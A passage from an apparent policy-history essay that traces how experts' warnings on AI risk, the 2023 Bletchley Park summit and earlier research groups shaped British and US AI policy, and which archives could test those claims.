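Some of the commissioners knew the arguments about long-term risk well. Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and Jason Matheny, a former researcher at Bostrom's institute, had founded CSET with funding from Open Philanthropy. By 2021 people with this background were helping to write national policy, but on a commission that Congress had set up to win a competition.

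### The change in 2023

ChatGPT did not immediately change British policy. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government published a white paper that described its approach as "pro-innovation", left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. That spring FLI called for a pause, Hinton began to warn about the danger and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. In late May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety.

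The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through misuse and problems of control. Britain also set up an institute to test advanced models, and leading companies agreed to cooperate with government testing. The Lords committee had set aside the subject of superintelligent machines five years earlier.

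The order of events suggests that ChatGPT made ministers pay attention to AI, but experts' warnings persuaded them to treat it as a possible cause of catastrophe. Earlier efforts had brought most of those experts together. Hassabis, Musk and Altman attended the summit, and the British government asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. All four had signed the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles.

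The British researchers had been building contacts with Parliament for years. They contributed to the inquiries of 2016 and 2017, and Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave of its sister centre in Cambridge also gave evidence on technological risks to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. CSER and Bostrom's institute both existed before *Superintelligence* came out, and FLI existed before the Puerto Rico conference. Their help in 2023 is therefore better evidence of years of groundwork than of the influence of any of the four events, although the book and the conference made these groups better known.

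The proposals are harder to trace. GPT-2's staged release was a precedent for studying a model before making it widely available, but officials could equally have copied the idea from aviation, which the White House had recommended as an example in 2016. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had ideas ready when the policy window opened, but none of the four events had opened it.

### Files and drafts from 2016 to 2023

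The White House science office's emails and drafts from early 2016 could show why it began its work on AI that spring. Planning papers dated before AlphaGo's match started on 9 March would rule out the match as the original cause, but not DeepMind's January announcement. Drafts of the October report could show whether anyone removed references to AlphaGo or *Superintelligence*, and why the council decided that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. People have been able to request Obama White House records under US freedom of information law since January 2022.

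In Britain, the most useful papers would be the drafts of the 2021 strategy and the advice that ministers received between March and June 2023. The drafts could show who proposed the sentence on non-aligned AI. The advice could show whether officials were already planning a summit before the extinction statement, and whether they relied on researchers from CSER and similar groups or on the companies.

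Schiff's Twitter data could also provide a quick test of GPT-2's effect, because the three years it covers include the announcement in February 2019. A researcher would need to pick out posts about misuse and loss of control and compare the weeks before and after the announcement. For the earlier events, someone could search congressional hearings and British parliamentary debates from 2012 onwards for the same subjects and record which books, people and events the speakers mentioned.
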